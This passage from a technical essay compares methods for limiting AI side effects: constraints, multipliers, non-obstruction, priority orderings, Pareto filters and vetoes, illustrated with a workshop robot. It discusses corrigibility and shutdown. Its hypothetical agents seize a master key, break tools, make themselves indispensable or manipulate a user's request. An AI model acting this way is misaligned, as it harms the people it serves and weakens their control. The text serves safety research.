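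Setting every loss limit to zero gives the strict rule against losses, so higher limits add some tolerance to that rule. They allow mild incomparable changes, such as a refit that lowers bicycle repair by only 1 point. They also allow small losses that bring no gain. An action that led to (4,4,4) would pass, although doing nothing dominates it and its total loss of 3 equals the broken saw's. A permissive rule would block that action, but it would also block any work that used up a little wood and improved nothing.

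Fixed limits depend on the units of each goal. If the designers double the auxiliary reward for bicycle repair, they also have to double its limit. A limit of 20 percent of the baseline value avoids this problem. When the baseline is 5, this is the same as a fixed limit of 1.

### Multipliers, or weights set by the limits

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the usual method turns the limits back into penalties. Each goal gets a weight $\lambda_i$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent maximises

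$$r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i \big(\ell_i(s,a) - c_i\big),$$

where $\ell_i(s,a)$ is the loss for goal $i$. This is a weighted sum again, but the designers don't choose the weights. After each period, the algorithm compares the average loss $\bar{\ell}_i$ with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(\bar{\ell}_i - c_i)\big).$$

A goal's multiplier rises while the agent exceeds that goal's limit and falls while the agent stays below it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier moves. A large enough task reward can always outweigh a penalty with a fixed weight, but here the multiplier keeps rising until the reward no longer outweighs the penalty.

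Suppose refitting is the robot's only shortcut and adds 0.3 to its task reward, and the staff restore the workshop every evening. The multiplier for bicycles starts at 0 and the step size is 0.15. On the first day the robot refits the workshop. The loss is 3, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 2 points, so the multiplier rises to 0.3. The penalty for refitting is now 0.9, more than the 0.3 it adds to the reward, so the robot does nothing on the second day and the multiplier falls to 0.15. On the third day the penalty would still be 0.45, so the robot again does nothing and the multiplier falls to 0. The robot refits again on the fourth day and the cycle repeats, so it refits every third day and its average loss is exactly 1.

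Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this kind of behaviour is typical. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare, an agent that keeps updating its multipliers will meet the limits on average in the long run, and its average reward will be close to the best possible. But the designers can't stop the updates and keep the policy the agent has at that point. In the workshop, that policy would either refit every day or never refit.

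Fixed weights can fail even when the designers choose them perfectly. In an example from the same paper, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region, but it has to leave the base after one step. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 and a step in either region earns $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent spends every other step at the base, so even if it splits the remaining time evenly, it spends only a quarter of its time in each region. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it enters one region and stays there. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to pick the right one. Giving the two regions different weights only makes the agent favour one of them.

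Limits on averages suit resources that are used continually, such as time or energy. They protect poorly against permanent damage, because a robot that refits the workshop for good has already done so on the first day. They also let the robot randomize between actions that would each break the limit. Suppose the designers limit the drop in the robot's expected abilities, and the robot refits with probability 1/3 and breaks the saw with probability 2/3. Its expected abilities are about (4.7, 4, 4.3), so no entry falls by more than 1 and the mixture passes. If the designers average only the losses, so that gains can't offset them, this mixture fails, but refitting with probability 1/3 and otherwise doing nothing still passes. To rule that out, they have to apply the limits to each action separately, which amounts to blocking actions one by one.

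### The omelette objection

Krakovna and colleagues accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid. But they consider constraints too inflexible as a general protection against side effects. For example, a ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette, however high the reward.

The workshop robot has the same problem if careful carpentry uses up wood and lowers its furniture entry from 5 to 4.5. Under a limit of zero, it can't make the picture frames.

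The simplest reply is to loosen the limit to 1, which allows the frames and still blocks breaking the saw, because the necessary loss happens to be smaller than the harmful one. But if the frames needed the last of the good oak, making them would lower the furniture entry to 3. Breaking the saw also lowers it to 3, so any limit on furniture that permits the frames also permits breaking the saw. A penalty could allow the frames and still prevent breaking the saw, since using the oak makes the whole task possible and breaking the saw only saves some time.

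Designers could also grant exemptions. Lifting the furniture limit while the robot makes frames would let it use the oak, but would also let it break the saw, since the only other effect of breaking it is a loss of 1 for packing. Exempting only the use of oak is safer, but the designers then have to list acceptable effects in advance, and they turned to general impact measures because they could not list everything that matters.

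A third reply is to let the agent ask its user about side effects. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018) starts from the strict position that a safe agent should change only the features its user has explicitly permitted it to change, then lets the agent ask about selected other features. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that cannot find a policy whose side effects it already knows to be safe. Their algorithm tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists.

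Asking seems the best of the three responses to incomparable changes. The workshop staff may not know how many points of furniture-making are worth a point of bicycle repair, but still know whether they want their bicycle stands replaced. Asking works only if people understand what they are approving and the robot asks everyone the change affects. For example, the staff might agree to a refit that the cyclists who use the workshop would have refused.

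### No loss for any goal a person might have

Limits can also protect people's abilities directly. Turner proposed a condition of this kind, called non-obstruction, to explain why people want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown. An AI is non-obstructive for a set $\mathcal{S}$ of goals if switching it on lowers a person's attainable utility for none of them:

$$V_P(\text{on}) \geq V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \in \mathcal{S}.$$

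$V_P(\text{on})$ is the value the person could expect for goal $P$ if they pursued it with the AI running, and $V_P(\text{off})$ is the value they could expect if they pursued it with the AI off. Both depend on how the person would really act, so an AI that talked people out of pursuing their goals would lower $V_P(\text{on})$ for those goals.

Suppose the owner of the workshop can attain (4,4,4) without the robot. A robot that makes whatever the owner orders might raise this to (7,7,7), which satisfies non-obstruction. A robot that fills the building with furniture regardless of orders might change it to (9,1,1), which would suit an owner who wanted furniture but obstructs the other two goals. Non-obstruction thus forbids a loss in any entry of a person's ability vector, compared with never switching on the AI.

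It also guarantees that the person loses no power on average, whatever probabilities $D(P)$ one assigns to the goals in $\mathcal{S}$. The change in average power is

$$\sum_{P \in \mathcal{S}} D(P)\, V_P(\text{on}) - \sum_{P \in \mathcal{S}} D(P)\, V_P(\text{off}) = \sum_{P \in \mathcal{S}} D(P)\,\big[V_P(\text{on}) - V_P(\text{off})\big].$$

Non-obstruction makes every bracket zero or positive, and probabilities are never negative, so the sum cannot be negative. Conversely, if the sum is not negative for any distribution, then non-obstruction holds, because a distribution can give all the probability to a single goal. The argument is much the same as the one for dominance and weighted averages. Designers therefore have to choose $\mathcal{S}$ but not a distribution. $\mathcal{S}$ can't contain every goal, since any AI obstructs the goal of never switching on an AI.

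In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt analyse non-obstruction in a model where an AI acts, a person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then decides whether to comply. The AI is obedient if it always shuts down on request. The person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever shutting the AI down would leave them better off, given what they know, than letting it continue. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance.

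An agent can do what a person really wants and still obstruct other goals the person might have. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the person's request and then does the opposite of what they ask, but still works out their values and shuts down when it should. If the person's values changed so that they only wanted the chatbot to obey them, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutting it down, so the chatbot obstructs that goal.

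In this model, Carey and Everitt's version of non-obstruction also allows an AI to make itself indispensable, because it compares keeping the AI running with shutting it down after it has already acted. Turner's version uses never switching the AI on as the baseline. Suppose the robot throws away the workshop's hand tools, so that the owner can attain only 3 for each goal with the robot and 1 without it. The robot passes Carey and Everitt's test because keeping it running is better than shutting it down. It fails Turner's because the owner could attain 4 before the robot arrived.

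Carey and Everitt close this gap with a third condition, caution, which requires that shutdown never leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility. They propose an agent that maximises its reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints, and prove that its expected effect on the person is never negative. However, the definitions of vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt admit that designers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest AUP and penalties based on future tasks as possible ways to encourage caution without that function.

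Another objection is that non-obstruction can forbid large gains in average power when people would serve one goal unusually well without the AI. Suppose that, left alone, people would devote nearly everything to one narrow goal, perhaps by mistake, and end up with abilities of (9,3,3). An AI that changed this to (8,9,9) would raise average power from 5 to 8.7, but non-obstruction forbids it because the first entry falls. The condition would allow an AI that led to (9,3,4). It can even forbid telling people about their mistake, if the information would lead them to hedge between goals and so do slightly worse on the one they were about to pursue.

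A small tolerance helps when the loss is small. If the AI has to preserve only 98 percent of each ability, it may give up 0.18 of the 9 points, but not a whole point. Nobody has shown how large the tolerance should be in general. The omelette objection applies to any rule that forbids a loss for each goal separately, including this one about people's abilities. Such a rule does the most harm where the default heavily favours a few goals.

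### Ranking the limits by priority

Separate limits can also conflict. If the robot has to take one of its three shortcuts, it cannot meet both the limits on losses and the limits on gains. The designers can resolve this by ranking the limits. The robot then takes the master key if the limits on losses rank first, or breaks the saw if the limits on gains do.

A lexicographic ordering ranks two ability vectors by the first entry in which they differ, as a dictionary orders words. It ranks every pair of different vectors. The refit ranks above doing nothing if furniture comes first in the vector, and below it if bicycles come first. Changing the scale of an entry doesn't affect the ranking, but the designers have to give each goal absolute precedence over the next.

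*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives priority orderings from assumptions about preferences. Dubra and colleagues had obtained a partial ordering by keeping continuity and dropping the assumption that a person can compare every pair of lotteries. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* keeps that assumption and drops continuity, which it defines as requiring that if $q$ ranks between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$. Someone who thinks any chance of an explosion is worse than a late order violates this, because no mixture of a punctual order and an explosion is exactly as good as a late order. Hausner proved in 1954 that, without continuity, preferences take the form of a list of expected utilities in order of priority.

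Shakerinava and colleagues show that two such numbers are enough when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every difference between safe outcomes. An agent with these preferences first compares the probabilities of avoiding that outcome. It compares expected utility among the safe outcomes only if those probabilities are equal. In a finite decision process with discounting, one policy is then best from every starting state, and it never has to randomise. Constrained processes can lack both properties, as in the example of the robot that refits one time in three.

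The paper also compares the three methods on a route-planning problem in which the shortest path crosses a danger zone. With $C$ for the length of the path and $R$ for the part inside the zone, the methods are:

- **Constraint:** minimise $C$ subject to $R \leq \delta$.
- **Penalty:** minimise $C + \lambda R$.
- **Priority:** minimise $R$ first, then $C$.

The priority method produces a path around the zone. In the paper's example, the penalty method produces a path across part of it, and the constraint can produce either path, depending on $\delta$.

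The priority method does well here because a completely safe route exists. Nearly all useful work has some impact, so an agent that puts low impact first may never start. Suppose the workshop robot has these ways to make its frames, and the designers look only at the furniture entry:

| Way of working | Task reward | Furniture loss | Best when $\lambda$ is | Best when the limit is | Best under strict priority |
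|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | above 2.17 | below 0.5 | Yes |
| Work by hand | 1 | 0.5 | never | 0.5 to 0.6 | No |
| Use power tools | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.14 to 2.17 | 0.6 to 2 | No |
| Rush and break the saw | 1.5 | 2 | below 0.14 | 2 or more | No |

Strict priority for furniture stops the robot from working. No penalty strength makes it work by hand, because handwork beats the power tools only when $\lambda$ exceeds 3, but doing nothing beats handwork once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. A limit between 0.5 and 0.6 selects handwork if it applies to each action rather than to an average. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend priority orderings only for objectives that people cannot trade off, and acknowledge that such cases may be less common in practice.

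Slack makes a priority ordering less severe. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022), the agent keeps every policy within $\epsilon_1$ of the best possible result for its first objective. Among those, it keeps the ones within $\epsilon_2$ of the best for the second, and so on. With a slack of 0.5 on furniture, the robot would work by hand.

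Slack and a fixed limit coincide in this example because the smallest possible loss is zero, but in general they differ. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with a journey. A passenger who must arrive within 30 minutes sets a limit, while one who accepts a trip up to 20 percent slower than the fastest sets a slack. In heavy traffic the 30-minute limit may be impossible to meet, but some trip always satisfies the slack, although the second passenger might still arrive very late. A designer who cares about an absolute level of ability would therefore want a limit, and one who doesn't know what level is achievable would want slack.

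Skalse and colleagues prove that a tolerance of $\tau$ at each decision can reduce the first objective by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in total, because small losses add up over time. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a total loss of 1.

Both papers also connect priorities to constraints. Tercan and Prabhu note that an agent can solve a priority problem with limits as a series of constrained problems. It checks whether it can meet the most important limit, adds the next one, and continues until the limits conflict. With $K$ objectives, the agent solves at most about $K$ constrained problems. One method from Skalse and colleagues optimises the first objective, then optimises the second while constraining the first to stay near its best value. Lagrange multipliers enforce the constraint, so each policy update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights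 that change during training.

### Nayebi's five-part objective

Aran Nayebi uses a priority ordering for a corrigible agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. In the basic version, the agent can act immediately, shut itself down, or wait for a person to approve its action or switch it off. Its objective has five terms:

| Priority | What the term rewards | Range |
|---|---|---|
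| 1 | Waiting for a person's approval | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | Keeping the off-switch as likely to work as before | −1 to 0 |
| 3 | Making only true statements | −1 or 1 |
| 4 | Low impact, measured by AUP | −1 to 0 |
| 5 | Doing the task | $-B$ to $B$ |

The agent does not compare these terms one at a time. It maximises the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, where $U_i$ is the term with priority $i$, and the weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$ satisfy three further conditions:

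$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

The number $|c_{\min}|$ lies between 0 and 1. The third condition works only if every action it is meant to exclude has an AUP penalty of at least $|c_{\min}|$.

If $B$ is 1 and $|c_{\min}|$ is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Waiting for approval instead of acting alone is worth $2 \times 34 = 68$, while truthfulness, low impact and the task can together contribute at most $44 + 21 + 2 = 67$ in favor of acting alone. Weights can work like a priority ordering in this way because every term has a bounded range and the higher-priority terms change by some minimum amount when they matter.

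These weights fail to imitate a priority ordering when impacts are small. An AUP penalty of 0.05 becomes 1.05 after weighting, while the difference between a good and a bad result on the task can be worth 2. The agent would then accept the impact, which under a true priority ordering it would do only if the higher-priority terms favoured it. Nayebi's term also compares the agent's beliefs before and after an action, as if doing nothing would leave the world unchanged. In a workshop where customers come and go, the agent could therefore be penalized for changes it did not cause.

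Wider gaps between the weights make the agent more robust to errors. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure in a single decision, where failure means acting without approval, lying or having an impact, is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ combines errors in the learned terms with planning errors, and each $\Delta$ is the margin by which the weights satisfy one of the three conditions. For the weights above, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 11 percent.

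The paper extends the result to many decisions, but with an assumption that is more restrictive than it looks. Every margin has to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\big).$$

The third margin, $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, is always smaller than $\alpha_4$. The sum in brackets is always larger than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights all exceed the fourth. Both can be true only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, so the discount factor must be below 1/9. An agent with such a discount factor values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The experiments with AUP used discount factors of 0.97 and 0.996. Larger weights don't help, because they raise both sides in proportion.

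The fourth term does not rank the auxiliary goals, because the AUP penalty is still an average over them. With 20 goals, reducing the agent's ability to achieve one of them from 1 to 0 adds only 0.05 to the penalty, and a good enough result on the task outweighs that under the weights above. To prevent this, the designers would have to lower $|c_{\min}|$ to 0.05 and raise $\alpha_4$ above 40, and they would have to raise $\alpha_4$ again for every goal they added. The agent would still wait for approval before acting, so with the original weights, protecting that goal would depend on the person noticing the loss and refusing.

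## Pareto filters: discarding only dominated actions

Limits require a number for every goal, and priority orderings require designers to put the goals in order. A Pareto filter, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, needs neither. It treats the task reward and the change in each ability as separate objectives. If only losses of ability count against an action $a$, its vector is

$$\mathbf{u}(a) = \big(R(a),\, -\ell_1(a),\, \dots,\, -\ell_n(a)\big),$$

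where $R(a)$ is the task reward and $\ell_i(a)$ is the loss for goal $i$. The agent discards an action if another available action dominates it, then uses some further rule to choose among the rest.

A permissive rule compares each action only with doing nothing, so it lets the robot scrap the bicycle tools during a refit. The Pareto filter compares every pair of actions, so it discards the refit that scraps the tools unless that refit earns even slightly more than the one that keeps them. The filter also lets the robot break a vase on the shortest path, because the detour takes longer and therefore doesn't dominate the shorter route.

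### What survives in the workshop

Suppose the robot can again make its frames by hand, which lowers its furniture entry to 4.5. The shortcuts earn more because they save time. The designers could count losses of ability as bad, or gains in the robot's ability, or both as separate objectives:

| Action | Task reward | Abilities | Losses are bad | Gains are bad | Both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
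| Do nothing | 0 | (5,5,5) | Discard | Discard | Keep |
| Work by hand | 1 | (4.5,5,5) | Discard | Discard | Keep |
| Break a tool | 1.3 | (3,5,4) | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| Refit the workshop | 1.4 | (8,2,5) | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| Take the master key | 1.5 | (8,7,9) | Keep | Keep | Keep |

If only losses are bad, the master key dominates everything else, since it earns the most and lowers no ability. If only gains are bad, breaking the saw dominates doing nothing and working by hand, because it earns more than either and makes the robot no more capable. The robot keeps the refit and the master key because each earns more than any action with smaller gains in ability. If both losses and gains are bad, the robot discards nothing.

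The workshop's owners probably want the robot to work by hand, but two of the three versions discard that option. A filter that ignores one kind of harm can discard a careful action and keep a faster one that causes that harm. Counting both kinds prevents this, but here it leaves the robot with all its original options.

### Maximal and optimal options

The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes two standards that people often confuse. An option is maximal if no available option is better, and optimal if it is at least as good as every other. With $\succ$ for "better than" and $\succsim$ for "at least as good as",

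$$a \text{ is maximal} \iff \text{no } b \succ a, \qquad a \text{ is optimal} \iff a \succsim b \text{ for every } b.$$

Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be optimal if some pairs are unranked. In the workshop, the master key is optimal when only losses are bad. When only gains are bad, three options are maximal and none is optimal. A finite set of options always contains at least one maximal option, so a Pareto filter always leaves the agent at least one option.

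Sen argues that choosing a maximal option can be entirely reasonable. He imagines Ashraf, who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. However carefully he thinks, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two attacks or to judge them equally bad. But he can see that either is better than the destruction of all of Iraq, so he has good reason to choose one of them over that. Sen also mentions Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't decide which of two haystacks was better, when it should have gone to either. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), he had already pointed out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging.

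This is a good defence of acting on a partial ordering when waiting is worse than either option. It is a weaker defence of an agent that picks any action the filter leaves. Starving is dominated for Buridan's ass, but doing nothing is often undominated for the workshop robot, which could also ask the staff. Sen distinguishes incompleteness that remains after all the reasoning from incompleteness that more information or thought would remove. Many gaps in an ordering of ability vectors seem to be of the second kind, because the staff's answer would resolve them.

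### How the filter weakens as goals are added

Each additional goal gives an option another chance to beat one that would otherwise dominate it. If two options have independent random abilities for $k$ goals, the probability that one dominates the other is $2^{1-k}$, as in a comparison with the baseline. This probability is 1/16 for five goals and about two in a billion for thirty.

With more than two options, each has more rivals that might dominate it. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study this problem for $n$ random points. Let $x_i$ be the chance that a random rival scores higher on objective $i$. The rival then dominates with probability $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k$, and an option survives if none of its $n-1$ rivals does. Averaging over all possible values of the $x_i$ gives the expected number of survivors:

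$$n \int_{[0,1]^k} (1 - x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k)^{n-1} \, dx_1 \cdots dx_k.$$

The formula gives these results:

| Objectives | Expected survivors out of 10 | Expected survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 29 |
| 5 | 8.1 | 157 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 765 |

The task reward is itself an objective, and gains and losses on an auxiliary goal count as separate objectives if both are bad, so a designer with three auxiliary goals may already have seven objectives. A filter can be useful with few objectives and many options. But Ilienko and Jin prove that with $n$ options, the filter stops discarding anything once the number of objectives $k$ is well above $2\log_2 n$. At $k = 2\log_2 n$, it discards about one option on average. That threshold is only about 20 objectives for a thousand options and 40 for a million, so adding options does little to offset additional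 objectives.

These figures assume that abilities change independently, but real abilities tend to rise and fall together, as they seemed to in the AUP experiments. All of an agent's goals share the same states, actions and physical laws, so a flat battery, for example, hinders many of them at once.

Even moderate correlation makes a large difference. Suppose the gap between two options on each goal is the sum of a part common to all goals and a part specific to that goal, both drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero. The gaps for any two goals then have a correlation of 1/2. The first option is ahead everywhere only if the common part in its favour is larger than every specific disadvantage. That requires one particular draw to be the largest of $k+1$ similar draws, which has probability $1/(k+1)$. The same holds for the second option, so one of them dominates with probability

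$$\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

For thirty goals this is about one in sixteen instead of two in a billion.

The correlation probably helps least with the task reward. A capable agent considers a harmful shortcut because it earns more reward. The safer action may therefore be better for all thirty auxiliary goals and still not dominate the shortcut, because it earns slightly less reward.

### Computing the surviving policies

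An agent usually chooses a whole policy, and a policy can be dominated even if none of its individual actions are. Suppose half the workshop's orders are for pine frames and half are for oak. Rushing a pine order earns an extra 3 and lowers the robot's ability by 1 point, while rushing an oak order earns an extra 1 and lowers it by 3. For either kind of order, neither rushing nor working carefully dominates the other. But a robot that rushes only the oak orders earns an extra 0.5 and loses 1.5 points of ability per order on average. Rushing only the pine orders is better on both counts, since it earns an extra 1.5 and loses 0.5 points.

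Designers therefore have to filter policies, which they can do with multi-objective reinforcement learning. The reward is a vector with one entry per objective, and each policy has a vector of expected total rewards. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The expected total for bicycles measures how many repairs the robot will make under its policy, not how many it could make if it turned to bicycles, which is its attainable utility. To filter by ability, designers first have to learn the attainable utility for each auxiliary goal, as AUP does, and then use each step's change in that utility as a separate entry in the reward vector.

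Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, divide methods for finding several policies into two groups. Outer-loop methods repeatedly solve a single-reward problem, using a different weighted sum of the objectives as the reward each time. Inner-loop methods look for many policies at once. For example, Pareto Q-learning stores a set of value vectors for every state and action and deletes the dominated ones as it learns. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train one neural network to produce the parameters of a separate policy network for each set of weights on the objectives.

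Weighted sums don't always find the whole Pareto front. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that optimizing weighted sums yields only a subset of it. If three policies score (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4), none dominates another, but the third is not the best under any weights. Even with equal weights, it gets 4 while the other two get 5.

A policy that chooses between the first two at random scores (5,5) on average, so it dominates (4,4). Hayes and colleagues explain that designers can use such mixtures to build the front from a much smaller set of policies, but warn that random choice is sometimes unacceptable. Patients would object to a doctor who picked their medicine at random, and a town below a dam would not accept a small chance that the operator drains the reservoir, however good the average. Limits on average losses had the same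 weakness in the workshop, and the remedy is similar. If each outcome matters, designers should compare outcomes before averaging them.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) presents an algorithm that finds the exact front, including its randomized policies, when the decision process is fully known. The expected totals of all policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Li and colleagues prove that neighbouring corners on the front almost always differ in the action for just one state. Their algorithm finds a first corner by maximizing a weighted sum of the objectives, with arbitrary positive weights. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from that corner in one state, drops the dominated ones, works out which faces belong to the front and repeats the process from the new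 corners. With five states and five actions, there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but only 20 differ from any given one in a single state. The algorithm still has to visit every corner of the front, and there can be very many.

### Multi-objective methods for side effects

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to treat low impact as an explicitly multi-objective problem. Its agent has a task reward and one measure of impact, which it calculates from the state of its environment, so nobody has to list the side effects. The agent selects actions by several rules based on priority orderings. The experiments also revealed a previously unreported problem in how rules of this kind interact with noise in the agent's value estimates.

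Noise is probably a problem for Pareto filters too, because dominance can depend on exact ties. Breaking the saw leaves the robot's bicycle entry at 5, the same as doing nothing. If the estimates contain small random errors, breaking the saw will seem slightly better for bicycles about half the time, and (5,5,5) will then no longer appear to dominate (3,5,4). Designers could tell the robot to ignore very small advantages, but they would have to choose a threshold for each goal.

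Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, prioritize the task over side effects, but let the agent sacrifice task performance, up to a fixed slack, to reduce side effects. Their later paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), illustrates the method with an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. A small slack lets the agent take a slightly longer route around the rug, but not one that takes ten times as long. The agent doesn't know in advance that dirt on the rug is bad, so it learns a penalty from human feedback or exploration, then plans again.

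Saisubramanian and colleagues avoid a weighted sum because the objectives may have different units, such as minutes and cleaning costs, and because weights need tuning and may not guarantee good performance on the task. They restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which matters because an agent that puts its task first will cause any amount of damage if avoiding it would exceed the slack. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to side effects that arise when several agents interact.

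The 2022 paper also proposes letting a person rearrange the environment, which can add a better option. Neither the fast route across the rug nor the slow route around it dominates the other. If someone rolls up the rug, the agent can take a fast, clean route that dominates the other two. This resolves the trade-off without weighing time against dirt, but someone has to notice the problem and be able to change the room.

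These studies all use priority orderings to select a policy, so they provide little evidence about how a Pareto filter would handle a long list of abilities.

### Choosing among the survivors

The filter's effect on behaviour depends on how the agent chooses among the surviving actions. If it takes the one with the highest task reward, the filter changes nothing except in a tie, because the highest-earning action can be dominated only by one that earns the same. In all three versions of the workshop, the agent still takes the master key. This rule avoids weighing the abilities against each other, but only because it gives all of them almost no weight.

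Random choice doesn't need weights either. When both losses and gains are bad, the robot picks each of the five actions with probability 1/5, so it uses one of the three harmful shortcuts 60 percent of the time. The probabilities also depend on how the designers list the options. If they list the refit in five colours, and colour affects none of the objectives, there are nine survivors and the chance of a refit rises from 1/5 to 5/9. The survivors of a Pareto filter can also be very different from each other, as careful handwork and using a stolen key are. One algorithm from Skalse and colleagues also ends with a random choice, but it first goes through the objectives in order of priority and keeps only actions that are nearly as good as each other on each one.

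Using a weighted sum as the final rule can select a more sensible action. If the robot subtracts $\lambda$ times the sum of its absolute changes in ability, it works by hand for any $\lambda$ between 0.12 and 2. However, this rule requires all the weights again, and the robot would make the same choice without the filter because no action dominates the one with the highest weighted total.

A person can choose without stating weights, but the choice still involves trade-offs between objectives. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends keeping objectives such as safety and fairness separate so that these trade-offs stay explicit. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that has destroyed a vase. With a single value function, it can report that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451, which explains very little. With separate objectives, it can report that swerving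 would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percent. The owner can question that estimate or decide that the small risk to the dog was worth taking.

People may also notice that an objective is missing when they look at the options. In another of their examples, people reviewing policies for controlling traffic see on a map that pollution is high around a school. They then split pollution into two objectives, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places. The workshop staff might notice that the robot's objectives don't include their own access to the storerooms, and add it before anyone loses the key.

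This works with five options but not with hundreds, and the number of undominated options grows with each added objective. Hayes and colleagues consider the full Pareto front typically too large and suggest narrowing it with what is already known about the user's preferences. If too many policies remain, the system can ask the user to compare a few of them, fit a preference model to the answers, and use it to score the rest. This brings back weights, but the system estimates them from the user's choices instead of having an engineer pick them in advance.

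## Vetoes and staying with the default

A Pareto filter can fail to rule out any of an agent's options. A veto rule avoids this by naming a default, usually doing nothing, and keeping the agent there unless an alternative passes a test based on a set of auxiliary goals. A rule against gains in the agent's power records an objection to an action for each goal for which it would raise the agent's attainable utility, while a rule against losses records one for each goal for which it would lower that utility.

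The word "veto" covers two designs. A strict veto blocks an action if any goal objects. A permissive veto blocks it only if every goal objects, so one goal that doesn't object is enough to let the action through. These are the objections in the workshop:

| Action | Objections to gains | Objections to losses |
|---|---|---|
| Break a tool | None | Furniture, packing |
| Take the master key | All three goals | None |
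| Refit the workshop | Furniture | Bicycles |

The permissive veto on gains blocks only the key, while the strict one also blocks the refit. Both let the robot break the saw. The strict veto on losses blocks the refit and breaking the saw, but the permissive one blocks nothing, because a broken saw doesn't affect bicycle repair.

Requiring every goal to object is therefore weaker than dominance, which ranks the broken saw below doing nothing. Under the permissive veto against gains, a robot could also take a key that led to (8,7,5), because packing would stay at 5. Designers can prevent this by treating unchanged goals as abstentions, which makes the permissive veto a rule based on dominance again.

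### Inertia in the theory of choice

The strict veto resembles a rule from economics. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed a theory for people who don't know the probabilities of events, a condition the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty. Bewley drops the usual assumption that a person can compare every pair of options and adds an assumption of inertia, which is that a person accepts an alternative to the status quo only if they prefer it.

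*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) explains how this works. The person considers a set $\Pi$ of probability distributions and prefers $X$ to $Y$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(X)] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[u(Y)] \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi.$$

Suppose the workshop's next job will be either furniture or bicycles, and the owner thinks the probability $p$ of furniture is between 0.3 and 0.7. Leaving the workshop alone is worth 5 either way. The refit is worth 8 for furniture and 2 for bicycles, or $2 + 6p$ on average, which ranges from 3.8 to 6.2. The owner has no preference, so inertia keeps the workshop as it is. If the owner learned that $p$ was between 0.6 and 0.8, the refit would be worth at least 5.6 and the owner would go ahead with it.

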